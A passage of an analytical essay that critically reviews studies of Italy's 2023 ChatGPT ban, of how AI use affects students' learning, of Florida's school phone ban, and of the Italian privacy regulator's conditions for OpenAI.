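People still quote the 50% figure, although Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced it. Their 2024 version has over four times as many users and combines releases with commits (saved changes to code), closed issues (bug reports or requests that someone has dealt with) and closed pull requests (proposals to add code to a project). For each user, they recorded whether any of these happened on a given day.

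The overall effect was a rise of 0.6 percentage points on an average of 23%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This result depends on allowing activity in Italy and in the other countries to follow separate trends, which are hard to estimate from eight working days. Without those trends, the ban appears to have raised Italians' activity by about 5%, a statistically significant increase.

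Kreitmeir and Raschky also split the sample by the age of each user's GitHub account. Users who had joined before 2017 produced about as much as before, but their chance of closing an issue on a given day fell by 0.8 percentage points from an average of 2%. This result is only weakly significant. Users who had joined in 2017 or later were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and the effect shrank after that.

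### What sixteen weeks of data add

Bonabi and colleagues tracked productivity for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks after it. They measured it by adding up each user's commits, pull requests and new projects. In Italy, this measure fell by 6.4% during the ban, with a margin of error from about 2% to 10%, and then returned to its old level.

Bonabi and colleagues matched Italian users to French and Portuguese users with similar profiles and past activity to make the groups comparable. The productivity estimate uses 298,632 weekly observations, equivalent to following fewer than 19,000 people for the whole period, rather than 88,022.

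Italian activity was also drifting down before the ban. Relative to the other countries, it was about 6% higher two months before the ban than in the last week before it. None of the weekly differences is statistically significant, but the drift is as large as the effect Bonabi and colleagues attribute to the ban. Their weekly figures imply a fall of about 4% if we compare the ban period with only the four weeks before it.

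The result for new programming languages is weaker. Bonabi and colleagues measure "skill acquisition" by counting how often developers used a language they had never used in an earlier project. This fell by 8.4% during the ban, but the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Among users with moderate experience, it fell by 15.2%. The fall was steepest for specialised languages (64.5%) and those used to program close to the hardware (50.1%), with no clear change for general-purpose languages such as Python. Bonabi and colleagues warn against taking the size of these percentages literally, because people rarely take up a new language in any given period.

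The measure also counts languages that developers use without learning them. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a short Rust program and uploads the result has used a new language, even if they couldn't write any Rust unaided. The fall may therefore mean that developers learned less during the ban, or only that they attempted fewer things they didn't understand.

The rise in knowledge sharing is the hardest result to interpret. Bonabi and colleagues measured it by counting reviews of other people's code, reports of problems and contributions to discussions. These did not clearly fall during the ban, but in the four weeks after it they were 9.6% above their pre-ban level. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's return freed up time for helping others. That doesn't explain why Italians shared less in March, when they also had ChatGPT.

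Much of the rise came in one week, 13 to 19 May, when knowledge sharing was 21% higher than in the last week before the ban. That week included Ascension Day, a public holiday in France but not in Italy, and many French workers take the following Friday off. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for the number of official working days, but this doesn't account for extra days of leave. The holiday can't explain all of the rise, because coding showed no similar jump that week.

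### The conflict over novices

In both studies, the ban affected inexperienced developers most, but in opposite directions. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that these developers produced more without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts and did not clearly change among the others.

Both results have plausible explanations. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT was giving beginners bad code that they couldn't recognise as bad. They cite a test by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also say the chatbot may simply have been a distraction. Bonabi and colleagues think beginners relied on ChatGPT because they lacked the expertise to manage without it.

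Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the other study was too short, because software takes weeks to design, write and test. Their own figures don't support this, since they find an even larger overall fall of 8.7% in the first week of the ban, nearly the same days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

The two studies define novices differently, but probably not by enough to matter. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced group is about half their sample, so it includes many people Bonabi and colleagues would call intermediate. Those intermediate users also produced slightly less during the ban, if anything, so adding them to the novices would not turn the fall in output into a rise. Both studies use account age as a rough measure of experience, since a veteran programmer can open a new account.

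What each study counts may matter more. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure is whether a user did anything on a given day, so a user who makes one commit counts as much as one who makes fifty. Bonabi and colleagues count the total, which depends heavily on the most prolific users. Suppose one student drops from 60 commits a week to 40 but is active on as many days, while five others each make one extra commit on an otherwise inactive day. The total falls by 15 commits but the number of active days rises by five, so both studies could be right about the same group.

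Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis with amounts instead of a yes-or-no measure and still found a rise among less experienced users. But they used logarithms, which reduce the influence of prolific users, so this result is not conclusive. Commit counts are also an imperfect measure of output, because a developer can save the same work in one commit or ten. If ChatGPT encouraged people to save many small changes, the count would fall during the ban even if the software progressed just as fast.

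Kreitmeir and Raschky's evidence that the quality of novices' work improved is less convincing than it looks. They measure quality by the share of a user's pull requests that the project's owners accepted, which rose by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.6%. The average is so low because the share is counted as zero on any day without an accepted request, even if the user had none under review. The measure therefore mostly reflects how often novices had a request accepted rather than how good their requests were.

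This measure had also been unusually low in Italy in the week before the ban, which Kreitmeir and Raschky use as their baseline. One of their checks shows that it had fallen by 0.6 points among novices from the previous week. Up to half of the apparent improvement could therefore be a return to normal.

The 15.2% fall may also be a poor measure of the ban's effect. Italian novices were still producing 8.5% less than before in the four weeks after ChatGPT came back, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Bonabi and colleagues interpret this as a lasting disruption to how novices worked. But something other than the ban could equally have been reducing their activity, such as university exams, since many new accounts probably belong to students.

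The average fall of 15.2% among Italian novices also seems too large for a tool that had been available for only four months. Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which developers with GitHub Copilot finished about 26% more tasks. If ChatGPT helped its users as much, losing it would cut their output by about 21%. Nearly three quarters of all Italian novices would then need to have been coding with ChatGPT and to have lost it. The overall fall of 6.4% would require the same of about 31% of developers, which is easier to believe.

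The ban probably reduced the total amount of code Italians published by a few per cent, and I put the most weight on this overall result.

 Neither result for novices is solid enough to guide a decision about who should lose access to a chatbot.

### Easter and the choice of comparison countries

The ban began nine days before Easter, when people in different countries start their holidays at different times. To check whether this explained their result, Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis for the week before Easter 2022, when ChatGPT did not exist. They found no statistically significant effect on output and took this as reassurance. But the estimate for less experienced users was a rise of 1.6 percentage points, almost as large as the 1.9 points in 2023, and it was not significant because the 2022 sample was much smaller. Less experienced users in Italy may be more active than those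 in neighbouring countries in the week before Easter, with or without a ban.

Holidays could also have exaggerated the fall that Bonabi and colleagues found. Compared with the last week before the ban, output was 7.9% lower in the first week, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. The first week ended on Good Friday. The fourth included 25 April, a public holiday in Italy that fell on a Tuesday, so many people could have a four-day weekend by taking Monday off. Portugal also has a holiday on 25 April, but France does not.

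The choice of countries probably matters less. Before matching, about 80% of the foreign users in Bonabi and colleagues' data were French, and France is also in Kreitmeir and Raschky's comparison group. Their results held up when they left out each country in turn.

### Other AI tools and evasion

GitHub Copilot kept working in Italy, so if developers had switched to it, the ban should have done less harm in programming languages that Copilot supported well. Bonabi and colleagues found a fall of 5.2% in projects written in those languages and 8.5% in the others. They conclude that few people switched, because the two figures are similar given their margins of error. The difference is in the direction that switching would produce, so some developers may have switched. But Copilot cost money, and in April 2023 it could only complete code, not answer questions.

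Researchers disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues point out that Bard reached the EU only in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Bonabi and colleagues' list leaves out Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model and remained open to Italians who had got through its waiting list.

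Both groups of researchers argue that VPN use makes their estimates too small, which is right if evasion takes no effort. But in 2023 Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the brief drop in releases to the time developers spent getting around the ban. If so, evasion would make the first days look worse and the later weeks look better.

Evasion of the ban can't explain why one study found a gain for novices and the other a loss. Whether losing ChatGPT helped or hurt novices, evasion would make the measured effect smaller but wouldn't reverse it.

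### Analysts' forecasts

Financial analysts publish forecasts of companies' earnings, which investors use to value shares. Bertomeu and colleagues compared analysts in Italy with analysts elsewhere who covered the same Italian companies, using the country codes of their office phone numbers to locate them. This is a good design because any news about a company affects both groups. The chance that analysts in Italy would issue at least one forecast for a company in a given month fell by 10.9 percentage points relative to those abroad.

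The working paper compares the ban only with the three months before it, so it can't rule out that analysts in Italy are less active every April. It also has no data on whether any of them used ChatGPT. The published version estimates AI use by running analysts' reports through software that detects AI-written text. Signs of AI use fell among analysts in Italy during the ban, and the effects were larger among those whose earlier reports looked more AI-assisted. Their forecasts also became less accurate.

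Detectors make mistakes, but they can still pick up a change if they are equally unreliable before and during the ban. The fall in forecasts is therefore the most convincing financial result. It may understate the loss to analysts who depended on ChatGPT, because some banks had already restricted the tool.

### Bid-ask spreads

The bid-ask spread is the gap between the price at which investors can buy a share and the lower price at which they can sell it. If a share costs €10.10 to buy and sells for €10.00, the spread is about 1%. Spreads tend to widen when traders worry that the other party knows more than they do. If ChatGPT helped investors understand company reports, losing it should have widened spreads on Italian shares.

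Bertomeu and colleagues found that bid-ask spreads widened by 2.8 percentage points. The average spread in their sample was only 1.6%, so losing access to a chatbot would have more than doubled the cost of trading a typical Italian share. That is hard to believe, and an error in the price data or some other event in April seems more likely.

The differences between companies partly fit the theory that losing access to ChatGPT widened spreads. Spreads widened less for companies with more foreign shareholders, who could still use it, and for those with more analysts or institutional investors. But spreads still rose about 2.5 points for companies with above-average foreign ownership, compared with 3.5 points for the rest. If lost access were the main cause, the difference should have been much bigger.

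Bertomeu and colleagues also found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings surprises, perhaps because investors had worked out less in advance. Both this result and the wider spreads appear in the published abstract.

### Share prices of exposed firms

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn in future, so it can react to a ban long before the effects show up in the company's accounts. Bertomeu and colleagues classed a company as exposed if workers in its industry do many tasks that ChatGPT could help with. The exposed industries were professional and technical services and the information sector, which includes telecoms, broadcasting and software. They left out finance because European banks were in turmoil that spring.

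The shares of exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than one would expect from other Italian companies and from similar companies abroad. This is a relative measure, so the shares did not necessarily fall by 9%. In the simplest version of the estimate, exposed companies in Italy did 4.0 percentage points worse than other Italian companies, while exposed companies elsewhere in Europe did 4.7 points better than other companies there. The difference is 8.7 points, more than half of which comes from the good results abroad.

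The timing of the fall also raises doubts. Exposed Italian shares fell 1.5% behind other Italian shares in the first three days, when the ban was a surprise, and 5.5% behind by the end of the four weeks. Most of the gap therefore opened while investors were also reacting to other news. The gap did not close in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors still feared regulation. That is plausible, but it would mean the fall reflected investors' reaction to Italy's regulators rather than the losses from four weeks without ChatGPT. The estimates also give large companies more weight, so a few of them could have produced the result.

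Younger and smaller companies did about 7% worse by the same kind of comparison. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that ChatGPT had helped such companies compete with larger rivals. The researchers found no significant effect on the Italian stock market as a whole.

WashU's press release *A cautionary tale* (2023) said the ban had harmed firms' productivity. But the working paper didn't measure productivity, and it says its results don't show the actual damage to Italy's economy. The share-price result is no longer in the abstract of the published version, which focuses on analysts and the flow of information.

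### Applying the 2023 estimates to today's tools

The average loss from a ban depends on three things that have all changed since 2023:

**average loss = share of people who use the tool × share of those who really lose it × loss per person**

In an invented example, 40% of developers used ChatGPT in 2023, the ban cut off three quarters of them, and each of those produced 20% less. The average loss is 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.20 = 6%, close to Bonabi and colleagues' estimate. If 90% now use AI and losing it would cut their output by 40%, a ban that again cut off three quarters of users would reduce average output by 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 27%. But if the ban covered only one chatbot and nine in ten of its users switched to a rival, the loss would be 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 3.6%. A ban on a single product could therefore reduce output less today than in 2023, while a ban on all AI tools would probably reduce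 it far more.

The argument that novices are better off without AI is now much weaker, at least for output, because it rested on the high error rate of early versions of ChatGPT. Current models make far fewer mistakes on ordinary programming questions. Commit counts don't measure whether novices learn less when they rely on a better tool. These counts are also becoming a less useful measure of people's work, because AI agents now write and commit code themselves.

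Four weeks was too short for companies to reorganise their work or hire people to make up for the loss of ChatGPT. The developers who lost access in April 2023 had also been using it for four months at most, so they could go back to the methods they had used the previous autumn. The Italian data included nobody who had only ever programmed with AI and so had no earlier method to go back to.

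## What students learn with AI and without it

Students learn less under a school ban only if they would have learned something from the tool. A student who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis again in simpler words loses that help when the school blocks it, while one who would have pasted in the whole worksheet may learn more without it. Researchers call the first use augmentation, because the AI helps with work students do themselves, and the second automation, because the AI does the work for them.

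A ban could also leave students worse at using AI, regardless of how it affects their knowledge of biology or maths. The evidence on subject knowledge is now fairly good, but there is hardly any on skill in using AI.

### Skill in using AI

Nobody seems to have tested whether students under a ban end up less able to use AI than students without one. Norwegian managers gave some job candidates higher ratings for having AI skills, but that doesn't show whether students acquire those skills through schoolwork. Italian developers tried fewer unfamiliar programming languages during their country's ban, but they had been using AI for their own projects, not to learn at school.

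Giving students access doesn't guarantee that they learn to use a tool well, or use it at all. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* cites two randomised trials of AI tutoring in which 40% to 47% of students never used the platform. Those who did use it averaged two to five minutes a week.

Teaching students how to use a chatbot may do more, though the results are mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes describe two experiments that gave students written guidance. In one, by Gallegos, later test scores rose by 0.22 standard deviations. In the other, by Franco and colleagues, students pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did no better in the exam. If written guidance can teach much of the skill, a student who misses a year of AI at school could probably catch up fairly quickly, especially since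 the tools change so much in a year.

### A timed assignment at Middlebury

Contractor and Reyes's own experiment tested what students learn about a subject with an ordinary chatbot. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. The researchers randomly assigned them to a room where they could use AI and every computer had ChatGPT open, or to one where AI was forbidden. Everyone then took a short test without AI. When they returned about a week later, the researchers gave them an unannounced second test and essay, also without AI.

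On the first test, students in the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. The gain was 0.28 SD, or about a third of a question on a five-question test. A week later, it was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. If AI had no effect, a difference that large would turn up about 7% of the time, so the lasting gain is likely but not certain.

The immediate gain may be somewhat too high because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted doing so, the gain fell to 0.15 SD. Excluding those the proctors caught left it at 0.24 SD. The second test is the better measure of learning because nobody seems to have broken the rules on it.

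The essay results are less stable. In the July 2026 version of the paper, essay quality changed little while students had AI, but in the October version the AI group's essays were 0.34 SD better. A good essay written with ChatGPT isn't evidence of learning, so the essays students wrote unaided a week later are more informative. The AI group's unaided essays were 0.24 SD better, though this result is also only weakly significant.

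The average combines students who used the chatbot in different ways. A research assistant read their conversations and found that, of the students who used ChatGPT, 61% used it only for help, 9% only had it do the work, and 27% did both. The students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in essays 1.5 SD better than those of students without AI. On a test a week later, they scored no better than the group without AI and, if anything, slightly worse. The students who had used it for help were still 0.24 SD ahead.

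This comparison fits the idea that automation harms learning, but the 9% were only about six people. They also chose to use ChatGPT this way, so they may already have been less interested in the subject.

Experiments that assign the type of use at random are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments that steered some students towards augmentation, for example by having the chatbot withhold answers or making students take notes. In four of the six, those students did better on later tests than students who used the same AI tool without steering.

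Students may not be good judges of how much they lose under a ban. Students without AI thought that using it would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, which was close.

### Two chatbots in Turkish maths classes

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a chatbot in a study of nearly 1,000 high school maths students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, one group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on material from teachers and gave hints rather than answers. The control group had only textbooks and other traditional resources.

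During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. The researchers then gave everyone an exam without the chatbots. The GPT Base group did 17% worse than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

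Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch". The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm, but they did not measurably raise exam scores, even though practice scores had more than doubled. A school would have helped these students by blocking GPT Base, and blocking GPT Tutor would not have measurably lowered their exam scores.

Other purpose-built tools have done better. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 SD on tests taken without AI. But many of those experiments tested tutors designed for teaching or had a teacher guide the sessions, so the average is a poor guide to what students lose when a school blocks ChatGPT.

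### Chinese students who took up AI on their own

The largest estimate of harm comes from a study of students whom nobody had told to use AI. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. In a June 2025 survey, students reported when they had first used generative AI, and about 80% said they had used it by then. The researchers combined these answers with up to three years of homework records and monthly closed-book exams.

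They used a version of difference-in-differences that allows people to start at different times. For students who began using AI in month *g*, the estimated effect in a later month *t* is

**(Yₜ − Y₍g−1₎ for those students) − (Yₜ − Y₍g−1₎ for students who never used AI)**

where Y is the average score and *g*−1 is the month before they started. For example, if the new users' average falls from 100 to 81 while the never-users' average rises from 100 to 101, the estimated effect is −20.

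After about six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but monthly exam scores were 20% lower. Entrance exam scores fell more slowly, probably because those exams cover several years of material. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, scores were 24% lower on high school entrance exams and 18% lower on college entrance exams.

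Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 8th percentile. This figure looks larger than it would in most studies because Strömberg and colleagues averaged each student's scores across seven to nine subjects, and averages vary less than scores in a single subject. In maths alone, scores fell by 22%, or 0.84 SD, which is still a very large drop.

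The losses were concentrated among students who seemed to be having AI do their homework. Almost no student without AI finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, but 81% of students who had used AI for more than five months did, and they typically got high homework marks and very low exam marks. The researchers can't see what these students typed into a chatbot, but it is hard to explain that combination another way.

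The time students spent on homework kept falling for several months after they started using AI, which suggests that they were getting better at using it. There is little other evidence that students improve at this through unsupervised practice, and the skill most of them seem to have gained was getting AI to do their homework for them.

### How far to trust the Chinese estimate

The students chose when to start using AI, so something else in their lives could have changed at the same time. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave to work in another part of China. Their children might start relying on AI and also do worse in school for reasons other than AI.

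Strömberg and colleagues answer part of this objection well. Before students took up AI, their scores were almost the same as those of students who never did, and followed the same trend. Sudden falls as large as 20% were also extremely rare among students who weren't using AI, with only five having one over a six-month period. Hardly anyone in the county used AI in 2022 and 2023, so if family upheavals often caused such falls, many more non-users should have had them. Smaller shocks could still account for part of the estimate, as Demombynes notes.

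The students also had to remember when they had started using each tool. Teachers told them to look up their registration date for each one, but nobody checked that they did. Scores did not begin to fall before the reported start, as they would have if many students had given a date that was too late. A date that was too early would only make the effect look slower at first.

The earliest dates are more troubling. Strömberg and colleagues find a penalty of around 25% in early 2023 for students who had been using AI for five months, and they follow one group that reported starting in October 2022. It is unclear what these students could have been using then, before ChatGPT came out and long before Baidu's Ernie Bot opened to the Chinese public. They may have got the date wrong or counted an older homework app as AI. But the penalty usually took about six months to build up, so a full one by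 early 2023 is hard to explain if they started in December or later.

Few students belong to this early group, because adoption took off only in September 2024, so the problem doesn't overturn the main result. But it weakens the finding that the five-month penalty shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the penalty shrank because students or teachers were adapting to AI, but the early figures may simply be unreliable.

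The loss is also surprisingly large given how little study time the students saved. They spent 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours a week on homework, or 5% to 6% of their total study time. The researchers suggest that homework is an unusually effective way to learn and that students probably outsourced other schoolwork too. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not measure the other schoolwork.

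Scores fell by 5% among students who used AI for up to an hour a week and by 30% among those who used it for five hours or more. We would expect this pattern if AI caused the losses, though heavy users may differ from light users in other ways. Self-directed AI use probably lowered many of these students' exam scores substantially, but the 20% figure is much less certain and shouldn't be taken as a forecast for other countries.

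### The argument over study time

Students who used AI but still spent 50 to 65 minutes on each assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. Some readers took this as good news about AI. *The 50 Percent Problem*, a critical essay on the study, quotes Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, who argued that AI users do as well or better "if you control for how long students spend studying".

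The essay replies that comparing only students with equal study times removes the main finding, and this reply is largely correct. One effect of AI is that students spend less time on homework, so the comparison leaves out much of the harm. Similarly, comparing only drivers and non-drivers who walk equally far would miss most of a car's effect on fitness.

Richards's comparison still answers the narrower question of whether AI makes an hour of study less useful, and for these students it apparently did not. The essay goes too far in concluding from the comparison that AI is "fundamentally harmful" to learning, since the students who kept up their homework time did not do noticeably worse. But there were few such students, and Strömberg told the essay's author that only four students spent more than 65 minutes on homework after using AI for over five months.

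### American evidence from maths problems and state tests

*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, the study of the ALEKS maths platform by Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, also found signs in the United States that outsourcing harms learning. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on word problems, while their time on interactive graph problems held steady. The researchers used supervised college placement tests to check whether students still knew the material. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% over the eleven quarters after the release. In unsupervised tests, the same odds rose by 85%.

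The opposite results are hard to explain by a weaker generation of students or a change in the platform. But the supervised result comes from only 6,698 answers, and its margin of error runs from a 2% fall to a 44% fall.

FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a 25% fall in the odds of solving a word problem correctly as a drop from about 80% correct to about 60%. But at 80% correct, the odds are 4 to 1, and cutting them by a quarter gives 3 to 1, or 75% correct. The raw scores may have dropped by 20 points, but the researchers' estimate of the change linked to AI implies a drop of about 5 points.

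*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* found no such damage in test results across the country. The study measures schoolwork use in each state by how much more often people searched for ChatGPT in term time than in summer. It then compares that increase with the state's high school test results in 2023 and 2024, after adjusting for lasting differences between states. When the term-time increase was 10 percentage points larger, the share of students meeting the standard typically changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

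The study uses children in grades 3 to 8 as a check, because most of them were probably too young to use ChatGPT much. If the states where students took up ChatGPT fastest had also been recovering from the pandemic faster or slower than other states, these children's scores should have shown it. Their scores had almost no relationship to how fast students in their state took up ChatGPT.

The weak point is the measure of use, which captures how much of a state's ChatGPT activity follows the school calendar. It includes university students and doesn't show how many high school students used ChatGPT or how often. Because the estimate uses only two years of data and adjusts for lasting differences between states, it also depends on how each state changed from 2023 to 2024. The differences in actual use behind the estimate may have been small.

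The result conflicts less with the Chinese study than it appears to. Strömberg and colleagues calculate that AI had lowered the county's average exam score by only 3.4% by June 2024, because few students had started using it and many of those had started recently. By June 2025 the figure was 9.9%. American students may have started earlier, but a study that stops in 2024 could still have missed most of the damage. The Americans may also have used AI less intensively than the Chinese students, or studied properly before important tests.

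### Why the results differ

| Study | Students | AI use | Study time | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | US undergraduates | Own choice, in a supervised room | Up to 35 minutes for everyone | Up 0.28 SD at once, 0.21 SD after a week |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Turkish high school students | Ordinary chatbot in maths practice | Set sessions | Down 17% |
| Same, GPT Tutor | Turkish high school students | Hints instead of answers | Set sessions | No clear change |
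| Strömberg and colleagues | Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 | Own choice, on homework | Own choice | Down 20% |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | US students taking college placement tests | Not observed | Own choice | Odds of solving a word problem down 25% |
| *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability* | US high school students | Not observed | Own choice | No clear change |

Free time explains much of the difference between the Middlebury and China results. The Middlebury students had put their phones away and had little else to do, so they used about 33 of their 35 minutes whether or not they had AI. With AI, they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. At home, a student who finishes an essay in ten minutes can spend the rest of the evening on something else. For this reason, Contractor and Reyes warn that their findings don't imply wider use of AI will raise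 learning overall.

The Turkish students also had set sessions, yet those with GPT Base learned less, so keeping study time fixed isn't enough. How students used the AI probably explains this. GPT Base would solve the problems students were supposed to practise. Strömberg and colleagues note that the researchers had also loaded the questions into the chatbot beforehand, which made the answers especially easy to get. The Middlebury task mostly required students to understand an unfamiliar topic, and asking for an explanation is a good way to do that.

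Supervision affects both how long students work and what they do with AI. For example, a teacher in the room can notice when a student is only copying. The World Bank contrasts the Chinese results with a trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria, where teachers guided students through after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot. The tutoring raised scores by 0.31 standard deviations.

The evidence on age is less consistent. In the ALEKS data, time spent on word problems fell mainly among high school and college students. In China, exam scores fell more among lower secondary students (24%) than among upper secondary students (17%). Teachers told Strömberg and colleagues that the older students had more supervised work and used AI more sparingly. Age may therefore matter mainly because it affects how much freedom students have, and in the United States the oldest students have the most freedom.

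New York's 2026 restriction stops after eighth grade. The ALEKS data suggest it leaves out the high school students who outsource the most work to AI, although the Chinese results are also a reason to worry about grades 7 and 8.

### From AI use to a school ban

None of these studies estimates the effect of a school ban. Strömberg and colleagues estimate what happens when a student starts using AI anywhere, mostly for homework. Blocking AI on school devices doesn't undo that, because students can still use a chatbot at home. Contractor and Reyes compare students working with and without AI in a room where the rule could be enforced on nearly everyone. Their results are closer to the effect of banning AI during supervised classwork, though they studied undergraduates at a selective college rather than schoolchildren.

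The effect of a ban depends on how much of each type of use it prevents:

**change in learning = (share of outsourcing prevented × loss from outsourcing) − (share of helpful use prevented × gain from helpful use)**

As an invented example, suppose that outsourcing homework to AI lowers the average student's learning at a school by 0.20 SD, while explanations from chatbots raise it by 0.05 SD, so AI is harming learning overall. The school then bans AI on its laptops. This prevents 10% of the outsourcing, which mostly happens at home, and 50% of the helpful use, much of which happens in class. Learning changes by (0.10 × 0.20) − (0.50 × 0.05) = −0.005 SD, which is almost no change. If the ban prevented 30% of the outsourcing instead, learning would rise by 0.035 SD.

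A ban can fail to improve learning even where AI does serious damage, if it mostly blocks helpful use. This is more likely because many students said they would keep using AI under a ban, and those who would keep having it do their work are probably not the most conscientious. No study has measured how much helpful or harmful use a ban blocks in a real school. The Turkish results suggest that blocking helpful use in class would reduce learning only slightly, at least in maths, because even GPT Tutor did not raise exam scores.

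### Florida's school phone ban

Of the restrictions with measured effects on students, the most similar to an AI ban is Florida's 2023 ban on phones in schools. Figlio and Özek (2025) studied one of the ten largest school districts in the United States in *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*. State law banned phones only during lessons, but the district required students to keep them silent and in their bags all day. It began punishing violations in September 2023, about a month into the school year.

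Every school in the district had the ban, so Figlio and Özek compared schools where students had used their phones a lot with schools where they had used them little. They measured use by the number of smartphones active at each school between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., and subtracted the number active on staff-only days to exclude teachers' phones. Student phone activity fell to about a third of its earlier level in the first two months of the ban.

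In the first year after the district began punishing violations, suspensions rose 12% more in the high-use schools than in the low-use ones, and in-school suspensions rose about 20% more. In-school suspensions rose by roughly 30% among Black students but did not change significantly among White and Hispanic students. Average test scores did not clearly improve that year, though they rose slightly in middle and high schools.

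In the second year, most of the extra suspensions disappeared, although out-of-school suspensions stayed higher in middle and high schools. Test scores rose by 0.6 percentiles on average and by 1.1 percentiles on the spring tests, which matter most to students and schools. Students also had fewer unexcused absences. Figlio and Özek estimate that better attendance could account for nearly half of the test score gain in middle and high schools.

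These gains are small. For the median student, 1.1 percentiles is about 0.03 SD. The true effect is probably larger, because the low-use schools also had the ban and may have benefited from it. Even so, the ban covered the whole school day and cut the targeted behaviour by about two thirds, which is probably more than a block on school laptops reduces students' chatbot use.

The comparison with AI has limits. Phones harm learning mainly by distracting students in class, where schools can enforce a ban, while AI seems to harm it mainly through homework. Teachers can also spot a phone more easily than an essay written by a chatbot. Preventing an hour of outsourcing work to AI might help a student more than preventing an hour of distraction. Florida's law also included other measures, such as blocking social media on school networks and teaching students about social media's effects.

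The pattern of suspensions may not carry over to AI either. A laptop filter blocks a request without anyone punishing the student, so filtering alone should lead to fewer suspensions. A rule against using AI for homework is more like the phone ban, because teachers have to catch and punish students who break it, and they are more likely to accuse the wrong student.

A phone ban may also make an AI ban work better. A student's own phone is the easiest way around a block on school laptops during the school day, and banning phones largely removes that option. Neither ban applies once the student gets home.

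Florida's results also show the risk of judging a school restriction too soon. An evaluation of the phone ban after one year would have found more suspensions and little improvement in test scores. New York and Los Angeles both set their 2026 AI restrictions to last one school year.

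## How bans end, and what was done with the time

A ban that many people evade can still be useful. A regulator can use it as leverage to change a developer's product, and a school district can use the time it provides to learn how the product affects its students. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, lifted its ban in return for changes to ChatGPT. The New York and Los Angeles school districts dropped their blocks without a similar agreement and imposed new restrictions in 2026.

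### Italy's conditions and OpenAI's answers

The Italian case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' credit cards, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The Garante opened an investigation after reading about the bug in the press. Its president issued the urgent order alone on 30 March, and the full board ratified it on 8 April.

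Liguori and Foco explain that the order cited five articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 5 contains general principles such as accuracy, and ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about people. Article 6 requires a legal basis for using personal data, and the Garante found no proper basis for training the model. Article 13 requires companies to tell people how they use their data. Article 8 covers children's consent, and Article 25 covers data protection in a product's design. OpenAI had no age check.

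OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder (2023). OpenAI met the Garante by video on 5 April and asked it to lift the order. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions. It would suspend the ban once OpenAI met the first seven, which were due by 30 April, while the other two had later deadlines.

| Condition | Due | What OpenAI did |
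|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains on their data | 30 April | Published a new privacy policy and help pages |
| Let people object to that use (two conditions) | 30 April | Offered forms for objecting |
| Let people correct false statements about them, or erase the data if correction is impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests, but was still researching correction |
| Show the privacy notice before sign-up | 30 April | Added links to the home, login and sign-up pages |
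| Stop using its contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Relied on "legitimate interest" instead |
| Exclude minors by the age they state | 30 April | Turned away under-13s; those aged 13 to 17 had to say a parent agreed |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without prior agreement |
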